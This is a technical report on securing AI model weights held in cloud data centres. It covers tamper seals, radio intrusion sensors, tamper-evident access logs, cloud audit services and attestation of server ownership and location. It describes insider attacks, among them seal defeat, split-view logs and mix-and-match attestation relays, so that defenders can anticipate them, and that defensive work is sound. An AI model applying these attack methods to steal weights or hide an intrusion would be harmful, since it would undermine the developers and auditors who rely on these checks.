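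Nuclear safeguards inspectors visit only from time to time. *Containment and Surveillance* (2008), from the European safeguards research association ESARDA, therefore requires a device to work without failure throughout an inspector's absence, for example three months, and any falsified data to be recognisable. The IAEA can check some cameras between visits. *Equipment Used in Safeguards*, an older IAEA page, reports that about 420 cameras had a remote connection to headquarters. It also describes housings that record the details of any tampering for an inspector to examine later.

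PNNL, a US government laboratory, recommends at least two cameras in case one fails, is blocked or gets knocked out of alignment. An insider might cause any of these problems on purpose and call it an accident, and the second camera would help show what happened.

PNNL also compares cameras with seals at the points where uranium enrichment plants attach and remove cylinders of material. It prefers cameras there because they can record every cylinder that passes, including those the operator never declared, while a seal only provides evidence about the object it is attached to. Similarly, a seal on a declared server in a data centre would not reveal an undeclared one.

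A developer could copy much of this arrangement by owning the cameras in its cage, holding the keys that verify their footage and sending someone to inspect the housings. But it would have to negotiate for the access that states give the IAEA under international agreements. The removal of nuclear material is also easier to detect than the copying of model weights, because an inspector can measure how much material is missing. Copying leaves the original weights in place, so a 15-minute gap in the footage may matter more to a developer than to a nuclear inspector.

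Even nuclear safeguards have drawn serious criticism from specialists. In *Nuclear Safeguards and Security*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory urged the field to take insider threats more seriously, improve its seals and have people try to defeat its security measures. Johnston's team had spent years testing seals there.

### How well seals work

A seal is a tag, wire or sticker that should show damage if someone opens whatever it closes. It doesn't keep anyone out. A developer could put a numbered seal across the lid of a server, record the serial number, and have an inspector look at the seal on the next visit.

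Johnston's team found ways to defeat every seal it examined. Los Alamos National Laboratory reported early results in which the attacks took from three seconds to two hours, with an average of four minutes. Most attacks involved opening the seal, closing it again and repairing any damage. More expensive seals were barely better, as each extra dollar in price added less than one second to the average attack time.

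*Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) extended the work to 198 more seals. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia) drew on tests of 94 seals to discuss protecting computers and storage media. A later summary from Los Alamos National Laboratory covers hundreds of government and commercial seals, some costing 10,000 times as much as others. The laboratory's team defeated all of them with tools and supplies almost anyone could get.

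The attackers were specialists, so a thief who had never handled a particular seal would probably take longer and might leave marks. A provider insider could make up much of that difference by buying the same seal and practising at home. Needing four minutes to deal with a seal is not much of an obstacle for someone who already has half an hour alone with a server.

Seals can still catch a careless intruder, or a technician who opened the wrong case and didn't report it. A broken seal shows that someone got in, but not who or when. If the inspector last saw it intact three months ago, the developer has three months of door records and video to search. A developer that uses seals should first ask a skilled person to try to defeat them, and should keep unused seals away from the provider's staff.

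Johnston also proposed anti-evidence seals, which start with secret information and erase it when someone opens the container. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Anti-Evidence Seals* lists four designs, including the Time Trap and the Tie-Dye Seal. An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence that someone opened it, which gives the intruder a chance to repair or replace that evidence. To hide the opening of an anti-evidence seal, the intruder has to restore a secret he never knew, which is harder.

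### Switches and radio sensors

A switch under a server's lid can immediately report that the lid has been opened. Some hardware security modules, which are protected devices for storing cryptographic keys, have similar switches. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) cites the module behind AWS's key-management service, in which triggering the switch erases the module's secrets. More secure modules wrap the electronics in a mesh of fine conductors, so that drilling through it breaks a circuit.

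Staat and colleagues consider simple switches weak against a sophisticated attacker, who might hold a switch down or reach in through another opening. A mesh protects much better, but it is expensive and hard to extend to a whole server. In an ordinary server, the switch also usually reports to management software that the provider controls, so an insider might suppress the alarm without touching the switch.

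Staat and colleagues proposed using radio waves to detect tampering. Two antennas inside the metal case send and receive a signal at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz. The waves bounce off the components, so the received signal depends on how the inside of the case is arranged. The system stores a reference measurement and raises an alarm when a new one differs from it by more than a set threshold. It can then delete secret data before an intruder reaches it.

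To test this, the researchers drilled holes in the lids of two cases and had a robot insert needles, as someone trying to tap a circuit might. In an empty metal box, the system detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick at a depth of 16 millimetres. In a working Dell server with its fans running, the robot inserted a needle 1 millimetre thick to a depth of 40 millimetres. The experiment lasted ten days, with the processor switching between idle and full load about every three hours.

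The laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 holes without any false alarms. Radio chips that cost less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108 holes. Fitting a device beside a memory module would involve opening the lid, which changes the signal much more than a needle does.

These results cover only the part of the server that the antennas reached well. The robot could insert a needle through 170 holes, but the researchers left out 53, nearly all because radio waves barely reached that area. They also expected the underside of the main circuit board to be poorly protected. More antennas could help, but someone would have to design and test the arrangement for each server model.

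Ten days without a false alarm on one server is also a short test for a data centre. If each server raised one false alarm a month on average, a ten-day trial of one server would have about a 72% chance of recording none, but 10,000 servers would produce more than 300 a day. A developer could reload the weights after each false alarm, so it would do less harm than on a device holding irreplaceable keys. But guards who get 300 false alarms a day are unlikely to investigate each alarm closely.

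The original design also depended on an attacker being unable to predict how an intrusion would change the signal. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, point out that a determined attacker might predict the change by building or simulating a copy of the machine, and could then transmit a signal to cancel it. They add a small panel inside the case with 64 elements, each of which can reflect radio waves in two ways. The system changes the elements' settings unpredictably, so the attacker doesn't know what signal to send.

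Shaygan Tabar and colleagues also wanted to use fewer radio frequencies, because a signal 7 gigahertz wide may break spectrum rules. In a desktop computer, the wide signal detected a thin needle at all 250 positions they tested. A signal only 20 megahertz wide missed 77% of them with the panel in one fixed pattern. Across 50 random patterns, it missed 36% to 70%. The choice of pattern therefore matters a lot, but the narrow signal is still much less sensitive with most patterns.

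Both designs need a trustworthy reference measurement. A genuine repair changes the inside of the case, so someone has to record a new reference afterwards. Staat and colleagues count being able to do this as an advantage over a mesh, which nobody can open and reseal. But if the provider's technician hides a device inside before recording the new reference, the reference will include the device and the system will treat it as normal. The developer would need its own employee at the rack for each repair, or would have to keep its weights off that server until someone it trusts had looked inside.

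## Access logs that reveal later changes

Badge readers, cameras and case sensors send their records to systems the provider runs, so an insider could edit the records after a theft. Cryptographers have long known how to build logs that make such edits detectable. The developer needs to store only a few bytes itself and doesn't have to trust the provider's storage.

### From a plain file to a hash chain

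The simplest access log is a text file with one line per event. Anyone who can write to the file can also change or delete a line without leaving evidence. Permissions and backups make this harder, but the provider administers both.

A hash chain ties each entry to everything before it. The system hashes the first entry, then hashes that result together with the second entry, and so on. If an insider later changes the third entry, the third hash and every hash after it change. A developer that kept the last hash from January can ask for the January entries again in June, recalculate the chain and check whether it still ends in the same value.

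But to check one old entry, the developer has to work through the whole chain from that entry to the end. This is easy for the door log of one building, with perhaps 10,000 entries a year, but takes much more work for a log that covers many buildings and customers. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) calculated that proving one randomly chosen entry in a log of 80 million could take 800 megabytes of data.

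### A tree of eight entries

A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The system hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs, repeating until one value remains, called the root.

Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, so this example uses a two-digit toy version. It combines *a* and *b* by taking the last two digits of 3*a* + 7*b*. The first two entries have the hashes 19 and 52, which give 421, so their combined value is 21. The toy version provides no security, because anyone could quickly find a different entry with the same hash.

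| Level | Values, left to right | Entries each value covers |
|---|---|---|
| Entry hashes | 19, 52, 37, 80, 25, 64, 93, 48 | One each |
| Pairs | 21, 71, 23, 15 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 |
| Fours | 60, 74 | 1–4, 5–8 |
| Root | 98 | 1–8 |

The provider signs the root together with the number of entries and sends both to the developer. If an insider then alters entry 3 and its hash changes from 37 to 38, the value for its pair changes from 71 to 74, the value for its group of four from 60 to 81, and the root from 98 to 61.

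Suppose entry 3 is a technician's visit at 02:10, and the developer wants to know whether it is in the log whose root is 98. The provider sends the entry and three numbers: 80, 21 and 74. The developer hashes the entry to get 37, then combines 37 with 80 to get 71, 21 with 71 to get 60, and 60 with 74 to get 98, which matches the root. This is an *inclusion proof*. With a real hash function, nobody could feasibly find a false entry that leads to the same root.

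A *consistency proof* shows that a new version of the log only adds to an old one. When the log had six entries, its root was 41, which comes from combining 60 and 23. The developer kept that number and now receives 98 as the root for eight entries. As proof, the provider sends 60, 23 and 15. The developer combines 60 and 23 to get the old root, 41. It then combines 23 and 15 to get 74, and 60 and 74 to get the new root, 98. Both roots contain the same 60 and 23, so the developer knows that nobody has changed the first six entries, without having to read them.

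Each doubling of the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. For a log of one million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash has 32 bytes. Crosby and Wallach needed about 3,100 bytes to prove that any single entry was in their log of 80 million. Merkle trees were already well known, and Crosby and Wallach contributed an efficient way to prove that each new version of a log leaves earlier entries unchanged.

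These proofs are useful only if someone requests them. Crosby and Wallach point out that a provider can tamper undetected with the entries a root covers if it knows nobody will ever check that root.

### Showing a developer only its own entries

A data centre's log also names other customers' visitors, so a provider may refuse to hand over the whole file. It could instead send only the entries for the developer's hall, each with an inclusion proof, but those proofs would not show whether the provider had left out any entries for that hall.

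Crosby and Wallach solve this by adding flags to the tree. Suppose the badge system flags entries 3 and 6 because they concern the developer's hall. Each value higher in the tree is flagged if anything beneath it is, and the hashes cover the flags. The provider sends the developer entries 3 and 6, plus the unflagged hashes of entry 4, entry 5, the pair 1–2 and the pair 7–8. The developer recalculates the root from these. If entry 8 had also concerned the developer's hall, the value for the pair 7–8 would carry a flag, and the provider couldn't remove it without changing the root.

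A proof that the list of visits to a hall is complete depends on correct labels. If the badge system files a visit under the wrong hall, the list for the correct hall will omit that visit, and the proof will still pass.

Hashes are also poor at hiding short entries. With 5,000 badges and 1,440 minutes in a day, there are only 7.2 million possible combinations, and a laptop could hash them all quickly. A developer could then work out who had visited a competitor's hall. The provider can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each entry before hashing it.

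### Split views and witnesses

An insider at the provider could carry out a split-view attack by keeping two logs, showing the developer one that omits a night visit and the auditor one that includes it. Both logs would have valid signatures, and each would pass every inclusion and consistency proof because it is internally consistent.

If the provider showed the developer and the auditor different logs, they could discover this by comparing their signed roots for the same number of entries. If the roots differ, the provider's two signatures are evidence that any outsider can check. Crosby and Wallach suggest that readers pass roots to one another, or that the provider publish each root where everyone will see the same one. Their scheme needs at least one honest auditor.

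A witness makes the comparison before anyone relies on the root. It stores the last root it signed. The provider sends the witness each new root with a consistency proof, and the witness countersigns the root if the proof is correct. The developer then rejects any root that lacks enough countersignatures. A witness sees only hashes, so the provider doesn't have to show it who entered the building.

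If the developer accepts a countersignature from any one of three witnesses, the provider could show one log to the first witness and a different log to the second. If the developer requires two countersignatures, two conflicting logs need four in total, so at least one of the three witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness refuses to do. Requiring three countersignatures from four witnesses would protect the developer even if one witness is dishonest, because two conflicting logs would need six countersignatures and at least two witnesses would have to sign both. The provider's other large customers would make good witnesses, since they have their own reasons to want an accurate log.

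The provider also has to produce roots often, because an insider can delete an entry without leaving a trace until a root covers it. With hourly roots, an insider could finish an attack such as TEE.fail and delete the record of his visit before the next root. A root every minute would leave him very little time to do this.

### Certificate Transparency

Web browsers already depend on logs of this kind. A website proves its identity with a certificate from a company called a certificate authority. If an authority makes a mistake or a hacker breaks into it, a criminal may get a certificate for somebody else's site. Certificate Transparency records certificates in public logs so that site owners can find any they didn't request. Nordberg (2014) noted in *Auditable logs?*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, that these logs use Merkle trees as Crosby and Wallach describe them.

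Major browsers reject a public certificate unless it comes with signed promises from log operators to add it to their logs. Chrome requires promises from at least two different operators, so a single dishonest operator can't hide a certificate.

Certificate Transparency works largely because browsers reject unlogged certificates, which makes them useless to a criminal. An unlogged visitor can still enter a data centre. The provider could apply a similar rule by keeping a door locked until a witness has countersigned a log root that includes the request to enter. But a network failure would then lock out the technicians who might repair it, and the rule wouldn't apply to fire exits or to anyone with a mechanical key. Site owners also know which certificates they requested, whereas a developer knows only about the visits it asked for and those that took one of its servers offline.

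### Keys that change after every entry

A door controller with a poor connection might send out a root only once a day, and a hacker who took it over in the evening could rewrite everything since the morning. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a defence for such machines, and one of its examples is a system that records people entering and leaving a secured area.

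The controller starts with a secret key and shares it with a trusted machine, which the developer could run. The controller adds each entry to a hash chain and uses the key to calculate an authentication code for the chain so far. It then hashes the key to make the next key and erases the old one.

Nobody can reverse a hash, so an attacker who takes control at 03:00 gets only the keys for 03:00 onwards. He can write whatever he likes from then on. He can delete the entry for 02:10, but he can't replace it with one that passes the check. The trusted machine can calculate every key from the first one, so it will detect the gap when it next receives the log. The controller also writes special entries when it opens and closes a log, so that an attacker can't cut off the end or claim that the log never existed.

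This works against a hacker, or against an insider who gains control later. An insider who controlled the machine from the start could keep a copy of the first key and rewrite everything. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a message in which Kelsey cautioned that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them. The developer can also calculate the keys, so a provider could accuse the developer of forging an entry. Kelsey mentioned a later version by Jason Holt that uses digital signatures, which could avoid that dispute.

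Schneier and Kelsey add that a machine with a reliable, permanent connection doesn't need their scheme, because it can send each entry to the trusted machine immediately. Data centres have excellent connections, so a developer should probably ask for entries to be sent immediately and reserve evolving keys for outages.

### What cloud customers can get now

The three largest cloud companies sell or include services that record some of their staff's access to customer data, or that let customers keep their own tamper-evident records.

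| | AWS CloudTrail | Google Access Transparency | Microsoft Customer Lockbox | Azure Confidential Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Activity in the customer's account | Google staff's access to customer content | Microsoft engineers' requests for access to customer data | Whatever the customer writes |
| Signing key | AWS, one per region | No signature among the listed fields | No signature in the documented process | A ledger machine, inside a TEE |
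| Delay | Signed summary every hour | Near real time | Request comes before access | Receipt after the ledger commits the entry |
| Main exceptions | Periods with validation switched off | Automated systems; legal bans on notice | Emergencies; accidental exposure; legal demands | Anything nobody submits |
| Physical entry | No | No method for recording it | No | Only if someone submits it |

Of the first three, CloudTrail is closest to the designs above. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* explains that the service hashes every log file it delivers and signs an hourly digest that lists the hashes. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, each digest also contains the previous digest's signature, so the digests form a chain.

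An outsider who takes over the developer's account can delete log files, but he can't sign a new digest to hide the deletion. An AWS insider who can use the regional key could sign a different history. To guard against that, the developer can copy each digest to storage outside AWS as soon as it arrives. If AWS later presented another version, the developer would have two contradictory digests, both signed by AWS. Validation covers only what happens to a log file after delivery, so the digest will still be valid if someone drops an event before then.

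A chain can break without tampering. AWS sends extra digests for files it processed late, and digests may arrive out of order after a delivery failure. If someone disables validation for eight days, AWS creates no digests for the files it delivers then. The next digest starts a new chain and doesn't refer to an earlier digest, so the developer should investigate any new chain it didn't start itself. The developer also has to run the validation, because switching on the digests doesn't check them.

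An entry in Google's Access Transparency logs includes the time and reason for the access, the employee's job category and the country the employee was in, according to Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs*. Google's sample entry reached the log about 13 seconds after it was created. Some entries list a "Support Agent" with no country, which means that an AI support agent had access. An entry marked as a data read shows that the employee had permission to read customer data, but not whether they read it.

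Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists the kinds of access that produce no log entry. These include access that the law forbids Google to disclose to the customer and access that doesn't target customer data. Access by Google's standard automated systems is also exempt if their code has passed a review by several people. This last exception is probably the most important for a model developer, because an insider who got a harmful change through review could read data without creating an entry.

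Read literally, Google's promise would cover a technician who copies a drive, because none of its exceptions mentions this. But the log can record only software operations, so it is hard to see how copying a drive would produce an entry.

Customer Lockbox lets customers approve or deny a Microsoft engineer's request for direct access to their data before the engineer gets access. A designated person at the customer receives the request by email, and it expires if nobody responds within four days. Microsoft does not trigger a request in an emergency, after a legal demand, or when an engineer sees customer data by accident while troubleshooting. These exceptions still applied in April 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Azure Lockbox Helps Customers Control Data Access by Microsoft*). Lockbox gives customers control over access by honest engineers, but not over theft by someone who never submits a request.

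Customers of Azure Confidential Ledger create a ledger and write the entries themselves. Microsoft runs each ledger on at least three machines, all inside TEEs. Microsoft's *Azure confidential ledger write transaction receipts* shows that the customer can get a receipt for each entry, containing an inclusion proof and a machine's signature on the root. A provider could send its door records to a ledger that belongs to the developer, giving the developer a tamper-evident copy.

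Microsoft claims that the design keeps out its own developers, administrators and data-centre technicians. But according to Microsoft's *Azure confidential ledger FAQ*, the ledger relies on Intel SGX to protect the data inside it, and all three 2025 attacks defeated SGX with physical access. A ledger of visits to a building is therefore safer on machines in a different building, preferably one run by another company. An administrator can also permanently delete a whole ledger. Microsoft tells customers that they don't have to store their receipts, but a developer that distrusts its provider should store them, because a receipt would still prove that a deleted entry had existed.

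### Entries that nobody wrote

These proofs reveal only changes made after the system writes an entry. They will still succeed if someone uses a borrowed badge and is logged under its owner's name, or enters through a door without a badge reader and is not logged.

Even a well-funded provider can lose log entries accidentally. Late on September 2, 2024, a bug in Microsoft's internal monitoring agents began preventing some of them from uploading log data. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*, a fix for a different bug in the log collection service triggered the problem. Microsoft detected it on September 5 and introduced a partial workaround two weeks later, restarting the agents or servers. Some of the data could not be recovered. Microsoft attributed the loss to the bug, not to an attack.

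The affected services included Microsoft Entra, which records who signs in to customers' systems. Mitiga, a security company, lists gaps in the Entra logs from September 5 to October 3. It also reports that missing records from a code-signing service led Microsoft to undercharge customers. This suggests that Microsoft calculated those bills from the same records, so customers couldn't have used the bills to check the log independently.

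A different fault affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a company's files. Its audit log should show each file it opens, but on July 4, 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found that it sometimes didn't, as he describes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. If a user asked for a summary of a file without a link to it, Copilot left an empty log entry, according to heise online's *Microsoft's Copilot falsified access logs for months*. A Merkle tree would have preserved the empty entry without revealing the missing access.

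Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it on August 17, 2025, but reportedly chose not to notify customers, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. If that is right, customers had no reason to look for gaps in their older logs, and some may still treat those logs as complete.

In March, nyxgeek (2026) reported in *Full Disclosure* a third and a fourth way to log in through Entra without appearing in its sign-in log, both of which Microsoft had recently fixed. Customers can also lose records through their own settings. SANS's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026) warns that one common log feed carries only about 40% of Microsoft 365's audit activity by default, and that nothing in the data shows the rest is missing.

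These cases mean that a developer can't treat a gap in a log as proof of theft, and that an insider who deletes records could plausibly blame a bug. The cases all involve software logs at Microsoft, so they provide no direct evidence about door logs. They also don't show that Microsoft is worse than its competitors, whose faults may have had less publicity.

### Making a missing entry visible

The system can number each event at its source. If a door reader's entries go from 4,117 to 4,119, the developer knows that one is missing. This could have revealed Microsoft's 2024 log loss if the software had numbered each event before trying to upload it. It would not have revealed the sign-ins that nyxgeek found if Entra never created events for them.

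If a numbered log loses its latest entry, nobody notices until the next event. The door reader can reveal the loss sooner by sending a heartbeat, a regular entry that includes its latest number, even when nobody has used the door. If the heartbeats stop, the developer knows that the recording has stopped too. AWS CloudTrail does something similar by delivering an empty digest after an hour without activity.

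Logging heartbeats takes little computing power. A data centre with 200 doors and one heartbeat per door each minute would produce about 105 million entries a year, or between three and four a second. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype could process 1,750 a second on one processor core. But a heartbeat shows only that the door's reader is working. An insider who wedges the door open, or holds down the sensor that detects its movement, can let people through while the heartbeats continue.

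Entries can also be altered on their way from the door to the log. A door reader with its own private key can sign each event immediately, as some cameras sign their video, so that an administrator of the central system can't alter it in transit. The developer then has to trust the reader's manufacturer and whoever installed it. An inspector could record each reader's public key during a visit so that the developer would notice if someone replaced a reader.

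Outside timestamps prevent an insider from creating a false log later and backdating it. Crosby and Wallach suggest publishing root hashes in a newspaper, which nobody can recall and reprint. Schneier and Kelsey propose that separate machines regularly record each other's latest hashes, so that anyone who rewrites one log must also rewrite the others. Either method shows that an entry existed by a certain time, but the entry could still be older than its recorded date.

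The developer could also establish when an entry was added by sending the log a new random number every minute and requiring the log to include it. If the developer also gets a signed root each minute, an entry between two of these numbers must have entered the log between the times the developer sent them. An insider could still add a false entry during that minute, but he would have to prepare it on the night of the theft, before he knew which other records the developer would compare it with.

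## Attesting whose hardware runs a workload

A door log helps protect a developer's weights only if the servers that hold them are behind that door. Ordinary remote attestation cannot confirm this, because the statement the hardware signs identifies only the kind of processor and the software it started, not the machine's location.

### What an ordinary attestation leaves out

Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* describes how a machine with Intel TDX produces a signed attestation, called a quote. Each processor derives a provisioning key from secrets fused into the chip, and Intel issues a certificate for that key. A protected program on the processor then creates an attestation key and has it signed with the provisioning key. The program uses the attestation key to sign a report on the confidential virtual machine.

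The report contains a measurement of the virtual machine's firmware and the values of several registers that record software loaded later. To record a new piece of software, the processor appends the software's hash to the register's old value, hashes the combination and stores the result in the register. The final value therefore depends on every piece of software recorded and the order in which the pieces loaded. The report also has 64 bytes for data the virtual machine supplies, such as a nonce.

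A developer can trace a quote's signatures back to Intel and conclude that a genuine Intel processor started the approved program. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* points out that a server in a garage would produce an equally valid quote. Flashbots has more reason than most companies to care who has physical access to the hardware, because it builds blockchain trading systems in which competing traders run secret code on shared machines.

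The chip makers' security guarantees assume that the hardware is in a guarded building. If it is in a garage, an attacker can take as long as he likes to attach a device to the memory. The developer can't tell from the attestation quote whether the hardware is in a guarded building or a garage.

A company that rents directly from Google has less reason to doubt whose hardware it is using, because it has a contract and starts its machines through its own account. There is more reason for doubt when a smaller hosting company says it runs on Google's servers, or when a developer's key server sends decryption keys to any machine that passes attestation. A developer's users also can't tell which cloud is processing their data.

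### How a garage server borrows evidence

Suppose an attacker has copied a model's encrypted weights. He has a server in his garage with a genuine Intel processor, and he also rents a server from Google. The developer's key server releases the decryption key only to an approved loading program, and the attacker wants the key server to accept that this program is running at Google.

The attacker's simplest option is to forward everything. The key server sends a nonce to the garage, he passes it to the rented server, and he returns that server's quote. The quote is genuine, but the key server encrypts its reply, which contains the decryption key, with the temporary public key in the quote. Only the TEE in Google's building can read that reply, and the attacker can't physically reach that machine, so forwarding doesn't get him the decryption key.

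Now suppose the developer asks for two documents, an Intel quote and a statement signed by a TPM that Google vouches for. The attacker runs the loading program on a server in his garage and gets the Intel quote there. He forwards the nonce to the rented server to get the TPM's statement. Both documents are genuine and contain the right nonce. If he has installed the same software on both servers, the measurements also match.

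*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) calls this a mix-and-match attack. It succeeds because the temporary key comes from the garage while the evidence of location comes from Google. The key server sends the decryption key to the garage, where the attacker can extract it with a memory attack.

To prevent this, the developer needs evidence that ties the location to the same processor that runs the loading program. Flashbots calls such evidence "proof of cloud", meaning cryptographic evidence that a workload runs on hardware a named provider vouches for. Google offers one version, Intel has specified another, and Rezabek and colleagues have prototyped a third.

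### Google's host registry

Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes how customers can check a confidential virtual machine that runs on Intel TDX. The customer generates 64 random bytes as a nonce and requests an attestation quote that contains them. One tool verifies the quote's signatures up to Intel's root certificate, checks Intel's list of revoked certificates and confirms that the nonce matches. Another compares the firmware measurement with a value Google has signed.

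A third tool then checks whose server it is. The Intel certificate supplied with the quote contains a Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), a 32-character string unique to the host machine. The tool looks up the PPID in Google's public registry of confidential hosts. If the registry has a record for it, Google has claimed the machine as its own.

A mix-and-match attack fails here because the attacker has no separate document to substitute. The PPID is in the certificate that backs the quote, and changing it would invalidate Intel's signature. The lookup also stops an attacker who buys a server and extracts its attestation key, because any quote he forges comes with that server's certificate, and its PPID isn't in Google's registry. A quote forged with a key extracted from one of Google's own hosts would still pass.

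The registry record in Google's example has two fields:

| Field | Value in the example | What it tells the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Zone | us-central1 | The region where Google says the host is |
| Timestamp | 2026-02-17, 11:25:12 UTC | When Google last provisioned and verified the host's attestation certificates |

Despite the name of the first field, us-central1 is a region, which Google divides into zones. The virtual machine in the example runs in the zone us-central1-c, so its owner already knew its location more precisely than the record gives it. The timestamp also doesn't prove that the host was in the region when it produced the quote, because Google could have moved the host since February.

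The PPID shows that a host belongs to Google but not which customer's virtual machine produced the quote. An attacker who rents a confidential virtual machine from Google would pass the lookup. Google therefore hashes together each virtual machine's project number, zone and instance number and puts the result in the quote's MR_OWNER field. The developer calculates the same hash for the machine it rented and compares the two.

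Google's host software supplies this hash. An attacker using his own server controls the host software and can put any value in MR_OWNER, so the comparison is useful only after the PPID lookup has succeeded.

Google's tool gets the expected project and instance numbers from the metadata server, a local service that gives a virtual machine information about itself. This is convenient for a demonstration, but an attacker who runs the tool on his own rented machine will pass the check, because the service supplies his numbers. A developer should instead run the check on its own computer and enter the numbers from its own rental records.

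Flashbots has added the lookup to the software it uses to verify attestations. The lookup takes a single web request, and customers can use it today. But it works only for Google's hosts, and Flashbots would prefer a method any provider could adopt.

A developer should save the registry record each time it releases a decryption key, because Google controls the registry and could later change or delete the record. Google could make such changes detectable by publishing the registry as a tamper-evident log with outside witnesses.

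### Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is a signed statement that a particular server belongs to a named owner. It relies on two identifiers. Each processor has a permanent Processor Registration ID. The server has a Platform Instance Identity (PIID), which it generates when it first starts and replaces after a factory reset.

When a provider receives new servers, it records their permanent processor IDs in an inventory. Intel signs a manifest that links each server's current PIID to the processors inside it. The provider checks that these processors are in its inventory, then signs an endorsement for the PIID. Later, the developer finds the PIID in the evidence that comes with a quote and looks for an endorsement of that PIID with a signature it trusts.

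The endorsement and the quote are separate documents, but an attacker can't usefully pair a provider's endorsement with a quote from a server in his garage. That server's evidence contains its own PIID, which no provider has endorsed.

In July, three Intel engineers set out the format in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026). It allows exactly one claim, the owner's name, which should preferably be an internet domain such as aws.amazon.com. It has no field for a country, region or building. A provider could ship a server to another continent without invalidating its endorsement, so POE gives a developer even less information about location than Google's registry.

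The endorsement can be signed by the provider or another organisation acting for it, but Intel doesn't sign it. The developer has to obtain the signer's root certificate separately. Bronk and colleagues recommend that verification software display the signer's name as well as the owner's, so that a developer can notice if an unexpected company has vouched for the server.

A provider should reset a server before selling it, which gives the server a new PIID that matches none of the old endorsements. Without a reset, the buyer gets a machine that can still pass as the provider's, as does a thief who restarts a stolen server without resetting it. Flashbots also warns that a dishonest data-centre operator could deliberately hand over endorsed servers without resetting them.

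The format has no way to cancel a single endorsement. The provider can revoke the certificate used to sign it, but this also cancels every other endorsement signed under that certificate. Using a separate certificate for each small group of servers limits how many are cancelled. Unless the certificate is revoked, the endorsement lasts until it expires. Bronk and colleagues advise providers to keep the validity period short, but Intel's software sets it to five years by default. At that setting, a server stolen one year after its endorsement could pass as the provider's for another four years.

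The PIID also stays the same when the provider installs Intel's security updates. This saves the provider from reissuing its endorsements after each update, but it means POE provides no evidence about the host's software. A provider's administrator could run an altered hypervisor on an endorsed server and try to infer secrets from the confidential virtual machine's behaviour. Researchers have demonstrated several attacks of this kind on TEEs.

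POE does not appear to be in use yet. Intel's format is a draft, not a standard, and it expires in January 2027 unless Intel renews it. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a moderator on Intel's forum announced the first version of a tool that extracts the identifiers a provider needs. Flashbots knew of no date for deployment, and there is no public sign that a cloud provider has started issuing endorsements to customers.

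### Data Center Execution Assurance

Rezabek and colleagues, most of whom work at Flashbots, designed Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) to check what software a host runs as well as who owns the host. DCEA has two roots of trust. Intel vouches for the processor that runs the confidential virtual machine, and the provider vouches for the same server's TPM by issuing a certificate for a key inside the TPM.

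DCEA works in two settings. On a managed service, the provider runs the hypervisor and gives each customer a virtual TPM, which does the job of the chip in software. On a bare-metal server, the customer rents the whole machine, installs its own host software and can use the physical TPM. The second version gives more protection and works as follows:

1. The server starts using Intel's Trusted Execution Technology. This measures the hypervisor and the virtual TPM software, and records the results in registers 17 and 18 of the physical TPM.
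2. The virtual TPM creates an attestation key that works only while those two registers hold the approved values. If someone starts the server with altered host software, the values change and the key becomes unusable.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key in its own Intel-signed report. The physical TPM signs a digest of the same public key. Intel's evidence and the provider's certificate now both lead to one key.
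4. The developer sends a nonce and receives an Intel quote and a TPM quote.

The developer then checks that both quotes are fresh and validly signed. It confirms that the hash in the Intel quote matches the key that signed the TPM quote, and that the certificate for the physical TPM comes from the provider. It also checks registers 17 and 18 against the approved values and compares the software measurements in the two quotes.

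For this last comparison, the developer has to replay the log of what the machine loaded, because Intel and the TPM group their measurements differently. For example, TPM registers 2 to 5 correspond to a single register in the Intel quote.

Rezabek and colleagues considered six attacks by someone who controls all the host software but can't touch the hardware.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Main defence |
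|---|---|---|
| Relay or mix-and-match | Combines one server's Intel quote with another's TPM quote | Key hash, sealed key and nonces |
| Forgery | Invents a TPM quote or false measurements | Sealed key, which altered software can't use |
| Inconsistent measurements | Tries to hide differences between two servers | Comparison of the two quotes |
| Interception | Alters messages between the virtual machine and the TPM | Signatures made with keys in the hardware |
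| Substitution | Presents another server's certificate or a different key | Key hash and the provider's certificate |
| Altered component | Runs a virtual TPM that signs anything | Registers 17 and 18 |

All six apply to a bare-metal server. On a managed service, Rezabek and colleagues count only forgery and inconsistent measurements, because they trust the provider to run the host software. They acknowledge that this version is weaker and depends on the provider's integrity.

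Comparing measurements catches only an attacker who failed to copy the software exactly, because two servers with identical software have identical measurements. The certificate and the key hash have to identify the machine, which Rezabek and colleagues say the measurements are not meant to do.

An attacker could also relay all TPM traffic from his garage to a bare-metal server he rents. The loading program would then hash the rented server's key, and the hash would match the TPM quote. The key works only if the rented server is running approved host software, so the protection seems to depend on that software refusing to serve a virtual machine on another computer. A developer would need to confirm this by reading the code before approving the software. Rezabek and colleagues want the hypervisor and start-up firmware to be open source so that outsiders can inspect them. Flashbots adds that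 strict time limits on the replies would help expose a long relay.

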